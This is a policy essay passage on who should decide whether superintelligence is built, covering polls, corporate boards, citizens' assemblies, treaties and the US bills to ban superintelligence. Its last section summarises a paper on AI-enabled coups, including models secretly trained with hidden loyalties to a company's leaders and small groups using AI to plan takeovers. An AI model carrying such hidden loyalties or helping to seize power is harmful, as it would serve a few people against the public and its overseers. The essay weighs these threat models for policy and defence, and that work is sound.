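Old people have the most to lose if superintelligence is delayed, but the polls don't show them calling for it to be built faster. In Bryson Gillette's poll, opponents of superhuman AI were older than average, but AP-NORC found that people under 30 worried more about AI's pace than people over 60. Worry about jobs may explain some of that difference.

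### Boards, assemblies and treaties

A company's board can decide quickly and knows more than any outsider, but nobody outside the company elects it. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Governments can also pressure boards. After the chief executive of Nvidia resigned in a scandal in November 2026, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him within a week, after Trump and his vice-president lobbied the directors.

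The public doesn't much trust companies with AI either. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Bryson Gillette's poll, technology companies came fourth among respondents' choices of who should decide about superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Scientists can estimate the danger of a launch better than voters can, but knowing that the risk is, say, 5% doesn't give them the authority to accept it for other people.

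Elected legislatures have a better claim to decide, and can enforce their decisions. According to Castro, Amodei says AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", but his company started building it without waiting for such a process. However, most legislators know little about AI, and they answer only to their own voters.

A citizens' assembly could help with the lack of knowledge. It brings together randomly chosen people, who hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. Ireland asked 99 citizens to spend five weekends on abortion law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that followed. An assembly on superintelligence could give better-informed answers than a poll, but whoever chose the experts could influence the result. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They could say how it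 should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

An international agreement could cover far more of the people at risk. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China and society deliberates, Common Dreams reports. But the two countries contain only about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that made a bad bargain. These would be serious objections to an agreement to launch a superintelligence, but an agreement to wait would need less consent from everyone else, because it would not expose them to a new danger and other countries could still join the decision later.

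### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Sanders's office describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Both bills are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

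The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than its sponsors' summary does. It covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, but not, as the summary does, AI that only matches people. The temporary pause covers more systems, and would apply to any trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules.

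The bill would give that department great power. Sanders and Casar explain that its secretary could adjust the computing threshold every year and that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled, while one who liked it could appoint a secretary who approved almost everything.

Other proposals are milder. Common Dreams contrasts the ban with the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits of recursive self-improvement.

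The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican votes even if they were united. The ban's sponsors would also have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That gives Congress a reason to act on AI, though some of those voters may have been concerned about their electricity bills.

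### Lasting power

An aligned superintelligence could still be dangerous if it obeyed too few people. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 65% of Americans called the concentration of power a good reason not to build superhuman AI, nearly as many as said the same about the risk of extinction. Some critics fear this concentration more than the technology. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who does not expect superintelligence and thinks the real danger is "technofascists".

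*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, describes several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, then sell it to the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. The paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any one group sole access to the strongest systems.

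These precautions conflict with some plans for preventing extinction. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be worth giving one actor a decisive advantage if that actor could then stop others from building a doomsday weapon. That might work under a trustworthy government, but later governments would inherit the advantage. Spreading superintelligence widely would reduce the danger of tyranny but make it more likely that somebody would use it to cause a disaster.

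Concentrated power also weakens the case for settling the matter with a single vote. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they might win the next one. If a majority approved a superintelligence and its controllers then became impossible to remove, neither side could reverse the decision. Voters would therefore need to know who would control the system and how they could take that control away before they approved a launch.
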